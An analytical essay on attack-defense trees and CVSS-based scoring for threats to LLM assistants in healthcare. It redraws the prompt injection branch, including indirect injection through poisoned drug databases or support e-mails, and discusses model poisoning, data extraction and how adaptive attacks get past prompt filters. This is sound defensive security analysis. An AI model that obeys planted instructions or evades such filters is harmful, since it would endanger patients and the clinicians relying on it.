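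The alternative is to draw only the attacker's act, "send unlimited queries", and attach the rate limit to it as a defense. This removes the duplicate, but until someone proposes a defense, the tree doesn't show that one is missing. That is a fair reason to include missing controls in an early draft, preferably with their own label. MITRE's CAPEC similarly lists weaknesses in a separate field from prerequisites, and any one of several listed weaknesses may be enough. Lallie and colleagues use the term "initial precondition" for a property that exists in the system without any earlier exploit. Removing one can make all the later steps of an attack impossible.

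A stolen session is different because it results from an earlier attack, so it can be a precondition in one part of the tree and an attack in another. Taking over a user's account is a precondition of prompt injection, while session hijacking is an execution step in the session branch. Intercepting web traffic is also a precondition of prompt injection and has its own branch. The overlap can occur within one branch too. Nagaraja and Bahsi write that an attacker must obtain session credentials, intercept traffic or have insider access before exploiting weak session handling. The hijacking that follows consists of stealing or reusing session tokens, so the theft can come both before the attack and as part of it.

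The same node can be P relative to one step and V relative to another. Lallie and colleagues explain that the result of one exploit is technically a postcondition but can serve as the precondition of the next, and that most researchers use "precondition" for both. An analyst may then forget that two nodes describe the same event. For example, Nagaraja and Bahsi score account hijacking and session hijacking differently, though either can consist of stealing a session token.

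### All of the conditions or any of them

When an attack has several preconditions, whether the attacker needs all of them or only one matters as much as what they are. Lallie and colleagues illustrate this with an attack graph, a diagram that connects system states to the exploits they permit. To overflow a buffer in a host's remote-login service, the attacker must be able to reach the service and must have user rights on the machine that launches the attack. Both are necessary, but the diagram has no symbol for AND or OR, so a reader might think that either is enough. Very few attack graphs record this logic, although defenders need it to choose countermeasures.

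The healthcare papers also leave it unclear whether model poisoning requires all three of its conditions (data access, retraining and weak filtering) or just one. One paper joins them with AND. The attack-defense paper joins them with "or", but its next sentence begins "When these conditions are satisfied", which suits AND better. The scores don't settle the question because the summary for this branch gives no vulnerability for any of the three conditions.

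If the three conditions are joined by an AND gate, a defender can stop the attack by removing any one of them, so good filtering of the training data would be enough. With an OR gate, the defender has to remove all three, which would include giving up retraining.

The branch has another problem higher up, where it puts poisoning, replacement and extraction under two general preconditions: access to the model's files and no integrity checks on them. Someone who corrupts the training data needs neither, because the hospital itself trains the model on the bad data, signs the result and deploys it. An integrity check would pass, since the file is exactly the one the hospital produced. Poisoning should require only its own three conditions, without the general two.

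### A separate path for indirect injection

Indirect prompt injection also has the wrong precondition in both healthcare papers. They place direct and indirect injection after compromise of the prompt channel, which an attacker can achieve in five ways, from hijacking an account to intercepting the web session. But an attacker can inject a prompt indirectly by planting text in a drug database or a web page, without doing any of these.

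Even if we read "prompt channel" broadly enough to include outside sources, the tree omits a poisoned source, which should then be a sixth item under the OR gate. "Compromise" would also be the wrong word for something like a support e-mail, which reaches the agent by the route the agent's owner set up.

Nagaraja and Bahsi had already named a better precondition in their account of the three layers, namely the use of outside content without sanitizing it. Their description of the G1 tree returns to the prompt channel. With that better precondition restored, the branch has two paths:

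```
prompt injection  (OR)
    direct path  (SAND)
        P: control what a user sends  (OR)
            hijacked account / hijacked device / malicious user /
            stolen API key / man in the middle
        V: submit the instructions
    indirect path  (SAND)
        P: outside text can carry instructions  (AND)
            the assistant uses the source's text unchecked
            the attacker can get text into the source  (OR)
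                source open to anyone / break-in at the source /
                compromised translator or tool /
                user tricked into passing text on
        V: exploit the source  (SAND)
            plant the hidden instructions
            the assistant reads them while serving a user
```

The attack on the drug database starts with a break-in at the source. In the e-mail example, the source is open to anyone, so the attacker starts by planting content. The assistant performs the last step of the indirect path, often at the request of an innocent user. The attacker can make this step more likely by choosing a popular drug but can't perform it alone.

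If direct and indirect injection each count as a single attack step, the original branch has 5 × 2 = 10 minimal attacks, each of which includes one of the five footholds. The redrawn branch has nine, five direct and four indirect. The original five pairings of a foothold with indirect injection are no longer minimal, because indirect injection doesn't need the foothold. Securing every account, device, key and web session therefore no longer blocks every attack in the branch.

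### Where to draw the line

In the redrawn branch, planting the text is part of execution. Nagaraja and Bahsi define preconditions using the example of a malicious instruction already present in an outside resource, but shortly afterward they describe inserting that instruction as the execution phase. The attack-defense paper treats the insertion as a precondition. It also lists the model's memorization of patient records as a precondition for extracting them, but treats it as a background assumption when scoring, because the scoring system covers only the attacker's reach and effort.

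The analyst chooses where to divide an attack into preconditions and execution, but can't choose the order of its steps. An attacker can't plant text in a source without access to it, and the assistant can't read the text before it is there. Let a be gaining access to the source, b planting the text and c the assistant reading it. SAND(a, SAND(b, c)) puts planting in the execution, while SAND(SAND(a, b), c) puts it in the preconditions. Both mean a, then b, then c, so they describe the same attack. A score that treats preconditions and execution differently, as the one in the attack-defense trees does, can still change when the division between them moves.

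The best argument for the convention is that an analyst at the design stage often can't draw the full sequence. They may not yet know who will maintain the drug database or how the assistant will fetch its entries. For every threat, they can still ask what would put an attacker in position and what the attacker could do from there. The answers make branches easier to compare and help divide the work, since the people who run logins and networks are often not the people who write prompts and filters. The line between preconditions and execution can be somewhat arbitrary and still serve these purposes, as long as it falls in the same place in every branch.

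One workable rule is that the preconditions end when the attacker becomes able to make the alteration the attack requires, and the execution begins with that alteration. The attacker alters the user's input in direct injection, the outside source in indirect injection, the shared memory in memory poisoning, and the training data in model poisoning. The rule fits flooding attacks less well, because sending too many queries alters nothing and any ordinary user can already do it. For these attacks, the preconditions would contain only the ability to send queries, and a rate limit would be a defense against the flood.

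## Scoring a path through the tree

To rank the branches of a tree, an analyst needs a number for each leaf and a rule for each gate. Nagaraja and Bahsi take their numbers from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. A CVSS base score combines exploitability (how easy a flaw is to exploit) and impact (how much harm results). The healthcare trees use exploitability for every node below the root and add impact only at the root.

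### Exploitability at the leaves

The exploitability of a leaf is the product of four weights and a constant:

```
E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
```

The analyst chooses a value for each metric from a short list. The weights come from the *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which maintains CVSS.

| Metric | What it rates | Values and weights |
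|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on special conditions | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | The rights the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person must do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

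A low-complexity network attack that needs no privileges and no help from a user scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, the highest possible value. With high complexity, the same attack scores 2.22. Because the lists are short and some weights recur, network attacks can have only ten different scores. For example, a low-complexity attack that needs an ordinary user account scores 2.84, as does one that needs a victim to click on something.

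An assistant that exists only as a design has no known flaws to score, so Nagaraja and Bahsi look for a CVE that resembles the attack step at each leaf and copy its four values. A CVE is a public record of one known vulnerability in one product. If several CVEs fit, they use the most exploitable one. If none fits, they adapt the values of a CVE with a similar attack surface. The method assumes that a flaw in one product can represent a whole class of threat.

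### The rules for the gates

An OR node takes the highest exploitability among its children, because the attacker can choose the easiest option. An AND node takes the lowest, because the attacker has to get past the hardest requirement. The SAND node that joins preconditions (P) to execution (V) also takes the lowest.

Before taking that minimum, the analyst adjusts V. If most of the preconditions have low complexity, V gets the label "low", and otherwise it gets "high". A tie counts as high. The new label replaces V's own complexity, while V keeps its other three values. If V* is the adjusted step, the score of the path is:

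```
E(path) = min( E(P), E(V*) )
```

The preconditions create the environment in which the attacker carries out V, so a stable foothold should make the next step easier, and one that depends on rare timing should make it harder. Nagaraja and Bahsi transfer only complexity because transferring privileges and user interaction would count those requirements twice.

### The prompt injection branch

Under G1, intervening in medical procedures, the attacker can gain control of the prompt channel in five ways.

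| Precondition | AV | AC | PR | UI | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked user account | Network | Low | Low | None | 2.84 |
| Hijacked user device | Network | Low | None | None | 3.89 |
| Malicious user | Network | Low | Low | None | 2.84 |
| Stolen API key | Network | Low | Low | Required | 2.07 |
| Man in the middle | Network | High | None | None | 2.22 |

The OR gate gives E(P) = 3.89. Four of the five preconditions have low complexity, so V* does too. Direct and indirect injection both work over the network without privileges or user interaction, so each scores 3.89. The path score is min(3.89, 3.89) = 3.89.

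At the root, Nagaraja and Bahsi rate the loss of integrity as high, which has a weight of 0.56, and set the losses of confidentiality and availability to zero. The impact is therefore 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. CVSS adds this to the exploitability score of 3.89 and rounds up to one decimal place, giving 7.5. This score is in the high-severity band, which starts at 7.0.

The branch's score depends on a single leaf, the hijacked device, because it is the only precondition that scores above 2.84. Nagaraja and Bahsi describe this leaf as malware on the user's machine, and malware often requires the user to open something. If the analyst changed user interaction to "required", the leaf would score 2.84 and the branch would fall to 6.5, which is medium severity.

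All three goals have an impact of 3.60, because each has one high loss and two zeros, so changing a patient's treatment counts no more than delaying access to records. With this impact, the least exploitable attack that CVSS allows (E = 0.12) gets a base score of 3.8, and every branch in the three trees must score between 3.8 and 7.5.

### Scores based on expert judgment

In their attack-tree paper, Nagaraja and Bahsi use a simpler score. They rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. They judge likelihood by the technical difficulty of the attack and how much the attacker must know about clinical or administrative procedures. Impact ranges from no clinical harm to life-threatening harm or system-wide failure. If a risk has several attack paths, they use the likelihood of the most plausible one. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scores 20 out of 25.

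This scale can distinguish a fatal error from a recoverable one, which the CVSS version can't. But it multiplies ratings as if they were measured quantities, so a rare event that threatens lives (1 × 5) gets the same score as a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1).

MATRA also relies on judgment but uses only three levels. Van hamme and colleagues rate each attack vector twice. Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill the vector requires, and residual success likelihood estimates how often the vector would work against the existing controls. A table combines the two into one likelihood. A malicious customer has little technical skill, but hiding instructions in a support e-mail requires little, so the fit is high. No control blocks the attack, so the residual success likelihood is also high.

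Each objective then takes the likelihood of its most likely vector, and the scenario takes that of its least likely objective. This minimum of maxima follows the same logic as the gate rules in the healthcare trees. A grid combines the result with impact:

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate (3) | High (6) | Very high (9) |
| Moderate | Low (2) | Moderate (4) | High (6) |
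| Low | Very low (1) | Low (2) | Moderate (3) |

When the malicious customer steals customer data, the risk is 9 because both objectives have high likelihood and the impact is high. The risk is 6 when the agent mistakenly cancels paid bookings, since the impact is also high but the model's error has moderate likelihood.

That last impact rating is doubtful. Van hamme and colleagues rated the impact of deliberate database corruption as high but that of accidental corruption as moderate. MATRA gives each scenario the highest rating from any threat source, so accidental corruption is also rated high. With a moderate rating, it would score 4.

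### What the minimum and maximum leave out

Suppose an attack has three independent steps and each succeeds half the time. The probability that all three succeed is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, but taking the minimum gives 0.5, the same score as an attack with one such step. An attack with ten such steps would succeed about once in a thousand attempts and still score 0.5.

The maximum, by contrast, underestimates the chance of success when an attacker can try more than one alternative. If three independent alternatives each work half the time, the probability that at least one works is 0.875, but the maximum is only 0.5. The maximum is right for an attacker who can make only one attempt, but people who attack an online assistant can usually try again. An injection that works one time in ten has an 88 percent chance of working at least once in twenty independent attempts.

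The events may not be independent. If one stolen password opens both of two locks, the second lock adds no protection and the minimum is exact. The probability that several events all happen is never higher than that of the least likely one, and the probability that at least one happens is never lower than that of the most likely one. Any error from using the minimum at an AND gate is therefore an overestimate, and any error from using the maximum at an OR gate is an underestimate. A tree with both kinds of gate can err in either direction, and readers can't tell which from the final number.

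Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate the risk when several moderate paths interact. They partly compensate by also looking at the full attack surface, meaning every feasible vector. Nagaraja and Bahsi can't simply multiply the step scores instead, because exploitability is not a probability. Two steps at 3.89 would give 15.1, far above the top of the scale. They use their path score to estimate likelihood, but it is easier to defend as a rating of the hardest step on the easiest route, much like the minimum skill an attacker needs.

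The choice of gate can matter more than any of this. In the branch of G2 where an attacker extracts patient data from the trained model, the three scored preconditions are an accessible query interface (3.89), missing rate limits (2.84) and weak output filtering (2.07). Nagaraja and Bahsi treat them as alternatives, so P is 3.89. If the attacker needs all three, P and the path score both fall to 2.07, and the base score drops from 7.5 to 5.7.

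The description of the branch suggests a third reading, in which the attacker needs the interface and needs at least one of the two controls to be missing. That gives min(3.89, max(2.84, 2.07)) = 2.84 and a base score of 6.5. This reading is probably the best of the three, because nobody can extract data from a model they can't query, and missing rate limits alone may be enough to allow large-scale probing.

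### How a new attack can lower the score

The majority rule has a more serious flaw, which is that it can make a system look safer when the attacker gains an option. Suppose a path has one precondition, with low complexity and a score of 3.89, and an execution step that also scores 3.89. The path scores 3.89. The analyst then discovers a second way to meet the precondition, with high complexity and a score of 2.22. The attacker can still use the easy way, so E(P) stays at 3.89. But the complexity labels are now tied, so V* becomes high and its score falls to 2.22. The path's score falls with it, and the base score drops from 7.5 to 5.9.

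The tie rule errs toward understating danger. Nagaraja and Bahsi call it conservative, but in risk assessment that term describes an assumption that errs toward overstating danger.

In an ordinary attack tree, an extra step never makes a successful attack fail. Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer proved in *Computational Aspects of Attack–Defense Trees* that an extra step also never lowers the result with graded values, if OR takes the maximum and AND the minimum. The healthcare trees would have this property if they used only those rules, but they also use the majority adjustment, which removes it.

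The problem could easily arise in the actual trees. The branch for session mismanagement has three preconditions. Weak authentication and uncleared context have low complexity, while missing isolation has high complexity, so the vote is two to one for low. An analyst might reasonably split missing isolation into two entries, one for conversation memory and one for the cache. If both kept the high label, the vote would be tied and the branch's score would drop from 7.5 to 5.9, even though the system had not changed.

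The paper's teaching example has one low-complexity precondition, which scores 2.8, and one high-complexity precondition, which scores 1.6. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this a "tie-free majority" for high complexity, although it is a tie. They assume that V* then scores 2.1, so the path scores 2.1 and the base score is 5.7. An attacker who uses the low-complexity precondition should face a low-complexity V, which would score about 3.7. That route scores min(2.8, 3.7) = 2.8, for a base score of 6.4.

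The rule can also make a hard step look easy, because it discards V's own complexity. Suppose that recovering another patient's prompt from a shared cache takes precise, repeated probing and scores 2.22. If most of the preconditions are easy, the analyst has to relabel the probing as low complexity, which raises its score to 3.89. Better access to the cache may help the attacker, but the probing still has to be precise and repeated.

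A simple fix would be to score each precondition together with V, using the higher of their two complexity labels, and then take the attacker's best score. In the example with two preconditions, the easy route scores 3.89 and the hard one 2.22, so the path's score stays at 3.89. Adding an option could then never lower the score.

### Thirteen of fifteen branches at 7.5

The three healthcare trees have fifteen main branches, and thirteen of them have a base score of 7.5, the highest the method can give. The exceptions are the man-in-the-middle attack under G1, at 5.9, and prompt flooding under G3, at 6.5.

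Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute the clustering to deliberate choices. They study systems that attackers can reach over the internet, assume no defenses at the start, and give each goal a single high loss. They argue that the absolute scores matter less than how much a score changes after a defense is added and where in the tree the difficulty lies. Prompt injection and orchestration errors both score 7.5, for instance, but the first depends largely on hijacked devices and weak guardrails around prompts, and the second on weak integrity checks and poor isolation inside the orchestrator. They warn against treating branches with equal scores as equivalent.

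An engineer can learn from the tree's structure which components to protect, without any numbers. But Nagaraja and Bahsi describe the numbers as mainly a tool for ranking and comparison, and a ranking with thirteen branches tied for first place doesn't help anyone choose where to start. Changes in score don't avoid this problem, because the analyst calculates them with the same rules, including the majority rule.

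The scoring rules cause part of the clustering. Each OR gate takes only its highest child's score, and the analyst has already chosen the most exploitable CVE for each leaf. A branch therefore gets the maximum score if one precondition and one execution step score 3.89 and the majority label is low. The more alternatives an analyst lists, the more likely one of them scores 3.89.

Where the scores differ, their order is hard to believe. Under G3, flooding the assistant with prompts gets 6.5 and disrupting it by tampering with the model gets 7.5, even though sending many long prompts must be easier than poisoning a hospital's fine-tuning data. The CVE used to represent prompt flooding had no official version 3.1 score, so Nagaraja and Bahsi derived the values themselves.

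They also fix the CVSS scope metric, which records whether a flaw in one security domain harms another. They set it to "unchanged" everywhere, on the grounds that all three goals concern the assistant's own domain. But patients' records are on a healthcare platform with its own trust boundary, so a flaw in the assistant that exposes them arguably changes the scope. The same attack would then score 8.6.

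### CVSS applied to single attacks

Researchers had doubts about using CVSS for language models before these trees appeared. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, rated 56 published attacks with CVSS and three other scoring systems. They chose eight attacks of each of seven types: jailbreaks with access to the model's internals, jailbreaks without it, prompt injection, evasion, model extraction, membership inference and poisoning.

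Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) rated every factor. The researchers averaged the ratings and checked the reasoning behind them. For example, Llama at first counted the attacker's own typing as user interaction, and the researchers corrected this error. As a test, they had the models score nine old CVEs, and the CVSS values exactly matched the official ones for seven. But the official scores had been public for years, so the models may have reproduced them from training data.

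The ratings hardly varied, except for attack complexity. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, and most attacks needed no privileges or user interaction. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that the existing systems are inadequate for attacks on language models. They recommend measures designed for such models, including an attack's success rate, which CVSS has no metric for.

Their conclusion goes somewhat further than their evidence. A metric that gives nearly every attack the same value is useless for ranking those attacks, but the value may still be correct. Some of the uniformity also comes from the choice of attacks. In another of the four systems, 53 of the 56 attacks had a working demonstration, as one would expect of attacks taken largely from research papers.

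Some of the printed totals are also wrong. Among the eight jailbreaks that work without access to the model's internals, two are scored 7.2 when the CVSS equations give 5.8, and one is scored 5.4 instead of 3.7. The corrected scores range from 3.7 to 8.2, which is wider than the printed range. The finding about individual metrics doesn't depend on these totals.

Nagaraja and Bahsi accept that CVSS doesn't vary enough when applied to single attacks, but argue that it can distinguish between whole paths through a system, where attacks combine across components. However, the tree rules separated their fifteen healthcare branches less well than CVSS separated single attacks. Thirteen of the branches have an exploitability of 3.89, one has 2.84 and one has 2.22. Calculated from the metrics that Mansour Bahar and Wazan list for eight prompt injections, three have an exploitability of 3.89, one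 has 2.22 and four have 1.62.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan rated their main example of indirect injection as high in complexity and requiring user interaction, which gave it an exploitability of 1.62. A plain instruction to ignore the previous prompt got 3.89. The lower score for indirect injection seems reasonable, since a planted instruction has no effect until somebody's request leads the model to read it. The healthcare tree loses this distinction because it scores both kinds of injection at 3.89.

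### What CVSS measures and who supplies the scores

FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* says that CVSS measures severity, not risk, and its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) repeats the point for base scores. A base score describes a flaw's constant characteristics and assumes a reasonable worst case across different installations. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* advises users to add metrics for current threats and for their own environment. Exploitability is therefore a weak substitute for likelihood. A flaw can be very easy to exploit yet attract no attackers, perhaps because the product has few users or contains nothing worth stealing.

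Critics have also found parts of the base equation unintuitive and unjustified, so NIST (2022) tested it against the judgment of the experts who maintain CVSS. NIST reasoned that if the equation matched expert opinion, security teams could trust its results without a justification for each part. Because such a test applies the whole equation to one vulnerability, it doesn't cover taking out the exploitability part, combining it across several vulnerabilities and then adding impact again.

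Nagaraja and Bahsi suggest moving to CVSS 4.0, which could describe some of these attacks better. Version 4.0 separates attack complexity from attack requirements, which are the conditions that must already exist in the target's deployment, and adds a metric for the latter. It also distinguishes passive from active user interaction. If a patient asks about a drug without knowing that its database entry is poisoned, that could count as passive interaction.

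Moving to CVSS version 4.0 would be harder than Nagaraja and Bahsi expect. They call it a straightforward matter of replacing the weights and keeping the gate rules, but version 4.0 has no formula that multiplies four weights. FIRST instead grouped the possible combinations of metrics into 270 sets, which experts ranked by comparing them. According to CERT/CC's *CVSS v4*, the values from six groups of metrics form a "MacroVector", which corresponds to an entry in a lookup table. An analyst would therefore have to invent a separate exploitability score before applying the gate rules.

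The supply of scores has also changed. Nagaraja and Bahsi rely on NIST's National Vulnerability Database as a large and systematic source. NIST (2026) reports that it has been unable to clear a backlog of unanalyzed CVEs that began in early 2024. It decided to move backlogged CVEs published before March 1, 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), NIST will also stop routinely issuing its own severity score when the organization that registered the CVE has supplied one.

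NIST still fully analyzes some CVEs, including those that affect critical software. eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) reports that the rest depend for their scores mainly on the organizations that register them, often the vendors. Old scores remain, but an analyst looking for flaws in recent AI software will find more entries with a vendor's score or none. The source of a score matters because changing one value for the hijacked device can move the prompt injection branch from high to medium.

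OWASP is developing a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on March 19 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. According to the summary *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, the system starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adjusts it for properties of the agent, such as its autonomy and the range of tools it can use. These properties matter for OpenClaw because an injected instruction does far more damage if the agent can run commands.

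AIVSS scores would need changes before they could be used in the leaves of the healthcare trees, because they rate severity, which Nagaraja and Bahsi deliberately keep out of every node below the root. Using them there unchanged would also risk counting the agent's powers twice, once in the leaf's score and again in the branches that exist only because the agent has those powers.

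## What a defense node does

Nagaraja and Bahsi score paths mainly to compare defenses. The comparison depends on what a defense does to the node it counters, and attack-defense trees have more than one convention for this.

In the simplest interpretation Kordy and colleagues give, a working defense blocks its node completely unless the attacker defeats the defense, for example when the thief forces the lock on the notebook's drawer.

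In the healthcare trees, a defense lowers a node's exploitability by changing one or more of its four CVSS values. For example, multi-factor authentication (a password plus a second proof of identity) raises the privileges needed to hijack a user's account from low to high, which lowers the score from 2.84 to 1.23. Nagaraja and Bahsi describe this as making a node harder to exploit instead of removing it, which is realistic for most security controls.

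Under this convention, however, a defense can lower an attack's score but cannot remove the attack, so every minimal attack in the untreated tree is still there after treatment. If a hospital switches off an interface that nobody uses, attacks through it become impossible, but CVSS has no value for "impossible", so the analyst has to delete the node.

### Defenses without attack nodes

The defense nodes in the healthcare trees have no attack nodes below them. Nagaraja and Bahsi instead use the score to account for how an attacker might defeat a defense. For instance, signing the orchestrator's files raises the attack's complexity and the privileges it requires, because the attacker now has to compromise a signing key. In a full attack-defense tree, theft of the key would be a separate node, and the analyst could attach a further defense to it, such as a secure vault for the key.

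Separate nodes would also help an analyst notice when one counterattack defeats several defenses. *Formal modeling and quantitative analysis of security using attack-defense trees* (Wideł, 2019) includes a tree for stealing money from a bank account. The same phishing attack appears under both "get user name" and "get password", because one fake bank website can collect both. In a hospital, a hijacked administrator's account might be enough to reset a clinician's second factor, approve a new device and widen a user's permissions. That one step would undo three of the controls Nagaraja and Bahsi propose for prompt injection, but they score each control separately.

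### Treating the prompt injection branch

Each control has a cost level from 1 to 4, based on engineering effort, infrastructure, the work of running it and disruption to users. Level 1 is a small configuration change that one engineer can make and users don't notice. Level 2 adds a light service or library, and perhaps an extra step for some users. Level 3 needs several teams and noticeably changes how people work. Level 4 is an organization-wide program that needs specialist skills and changes to the architecture.

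For the five preconditions of prompt injection under G1 (intervening in medical procedures), Nagaraja and Bahsi propose these controls:

| Precondition | Controls and cost levels | Change in CVSS values | E before | E after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked user account | Multi-factor authentication (3), short-lived session tokens (2) | Privileges low to high, complexity low to high | 2.84 | 0.71 |
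| Hijacked user device | Endpoint protection (2), tying sessions to known devices (3) | Complexity low to high, privileges none to low | 3.89 | 1.62 |
| Malicious user | Role-based access control (2) | Privileges low to high | 2.84 | 1.23 |
| Stolen API key | Narrower permissions for each key (2) | Privileges low to high | 2.07 | 0.90 |
| Man in the middle | Stronger encryption with certificate checks (2) | Privileges none to low | 2.22 | 1.62 |

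At the injection step, the system can normalize or paraphrase the input (level 2), use delimiters to separate data from instructions (level 1), or filter out attempts to override its instructions (levels 2 to 3). Each control raises attack complexity from low to high. Requiring a clinician's approval before any high-impact action (level 4) changes user interaction from "none" to "required".

Nagaraja and Bahsi compare four treatments with the untreated branch:

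| Treatment | E of preconditions | E of injection step | Path score | Base score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Harden the hijacked device only | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Guard the injection step only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all preconditions and add approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

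Hardening one precondition has a limited effect because the attacker can switch to a hijacked account or a malicious user, both at 2.84. Under the majority rule, hardening all five also makes the injection step harder because three of them now have high complexity.

The third row depends on which defense raises the complexity of the hijacked device precondition. The treatment table lists both changes to this precondition under device binding, but the text attributes the higher complexity to endpoint protection. With device binding alone, the precondition would score 2.84 and keep its low complexity. Most of the preconditions would then have low complexity, and the path would score 2.84 instead of 1.62.

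The cost column is hard to use for budgeting. It gives the range of cost levels in a bundle, so a single control is rated 3 and a bundle of at least six controls is rated 2–3. Nagaraja and Bahsi set out to find the greatest reduction per unit of cost, but ordinal levels have no unit and can't be added.

The second treatment table covers orchestration errors and matches the first table's path scores in four of five rows. In the remaining row, guarding the execution step alone lowers the path score to 1.62 instead of 2.22. These controls include a list of permitted tasks, signed task plans, an enforced task order and signed answers from tools. They require the attacker to have a verified identity, whereas the prompt guardrails only raise complexity. Costs are higher than in the first table: 2–4 for hardening the main preconditions or guarding execution, and 3–4 for the two larger treatments.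 By these figures, guarding execution lowers the score as much as hardening every precondition, possibly for less money.

### Why human approval leaves the score unchanged

Approval is the most expensive control in the prompt injection table, yet adding it to hardened preconditions doesn't change the path score. The path score is the lower of its two parts' scores. After hardening, the preconditions score 1.62 and the injection step scores 2.22. Approval lowers the injection step to 1.62. The two scores tie because CVSS happens to use 0.62 both for low privileges and for required user interaction. If approval had lowered the injection step any further, the path score would have fallen.

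Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this saturation a practical advantage. Once one stage is hard enough, the score discourages "double-paying" for controls on the other. They accept that a hospital may still want approval for governance or as a fail-safe.

The objection to a rule that takes the minimum is that it can't represent the benefit of layered defenses, which people build because any layer can fail. Suppose hardened logins stop half of all attackers, and clinicians independently catch nine in ten of the dangerous actions that follow. One attacker in twenty then succeeds, compared with one in two without the clinicians.

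An analyst can recover some of it by removing each control in turn and recalculating. Suppose the device controls fail, perhaps because somebody exempted an old laptop. If the hospital relies on hardened preconditions alone, the path's score returns to 3.89, because hijacking a device is easy again and most preconditions have low complexity. With approval in place, the score rises only to 2.84. This comparison shows the value of approval better than the unchanged score in the table.

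The user interaction metric in CVSS is also a poor fit for human approval. It usually describes a victim who has to click on something, whereas an approver is there to refuse unsafe actions. The metric gives the same weight to a careful clinician and one who approves everything. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

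### Detection and insiders

Logging, alerts and audits leave every score unchanged. Nagaraja and Bahsi reason that these controls help an organization respond but don't make any single exploit harder. This fits what exploitability measures, but it undervalues detection when an attacker needs several tries. If an injection works one time in ten and an alert leads staff to block the attacker after five attempts instead of twenty, the chance of at least one success falls from 88 percent to 41 percent.

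The distinction is also hard to apply consistently. Endpoint detection and response software, which works partly by spotting suspicious behavior, raises complexity in the first table, but monitoring prompts for suspicious behavior changes nothing.

The treatment of insiders is more doubtful. Role-based access control gives each user only the permissions of their role. Nagaraja and Bahsi model it as raising the privileges required for an attack from low to high, because low-privilege accounts can no longer reach high-impact clinical functions. The control makes an attack harder for a malicious patient or receptionist, but not for a malicious doctor, who already has the privileges.

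If the analyst leaves the malicious user at 2.84, hardening the other four preconditions lowers the path only to 2.22. Approval then lowers it to 1.62, provided someone other than the malicious doctor gives it. The finding that approval adds nothing therefore depends on the assumption that access control stops insiders.

### The table with indirect injection as its own path

All of these figures also assume that indirect injection requires one of the five footholds, whereas the redrawn branch gives it its own path. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing defenses against indirect injection, also treats it as a separate route. The attacker in the benchmark can write to at least one place the agent will read, such as a hotel review, but has no access to the agent's internals or the user's account.

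Suppose that anyone can plant text in the source, so planting scores 3.89. The branch then takes the higher of the direct and indirect path scores. If planting requires an ordinary, low-privilege account at the source, it scores 2.84 instead. The treatments now compare as follows:

| Treatment | Published path score | Anyone can plant text | Planting needs an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
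| Harden the hijacked device only | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 |
| Harden all five preconditions | 1.62 | 3.89 | 2.84 |
| Guard the injection step only | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Harden all five and add approval | 1.62 | 2.84 | 2.84 |

If anyone can plant text, hardening all five preconditions does not change the branch's score. Guarding the injection step becomes the best treatment in the table, because its controls apply to both direct and indirect injection. Approval now lowers the score from 3.89 to 2.84. The score doesn't fall to 1.62 because the higher complexity in the published row came from the hardened preconditions, which the indirect path avoids.

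Hardening is still at 2.84 in the last column, so the hospital would benefit from finding out who can edit its outside sources before it pays for the other controls. The scores in the table use Nagaraja and Bahsi's assumption that indirect injection needs no user interaction. If the analyst counts an innocent user's question as interaction, approval can't lower the indirect path's score, because the user interaction metric is already set to "required".

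By these scores, delimiters are a better defense than a clinician's approval, and their cost level is 1 rather than 4. Delimiters alone would lower the injection step's score to 2.22, while approval alone would lower it only to 2.84, because CVSS gives more weight to the change in complexity. This ranking depends on the assumption that delimiters and filters really make injection hard.

### Prompt filters against an attacker who adapts

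The evidence for that assumption is weak. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attackers who adapt to a defense can usually get past protective prompts and filters.

Ma and colleagues have since tested ten defenses against a more modest attacker. A language model rewrites the planted text over six rounds, guided only by how often each version succeeds. The test includes several filters that screen text before the agent reads it. These are the attack success rates on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

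| Filter | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |

Without any defense, the adapted attacks succeeded 52.4 percent of the time, so the filters did help. The choice of model also matters, since PIGuard let through only 4.6 percent of the adapted attacks on Gemini-2.5-Flash, which resists injection better.

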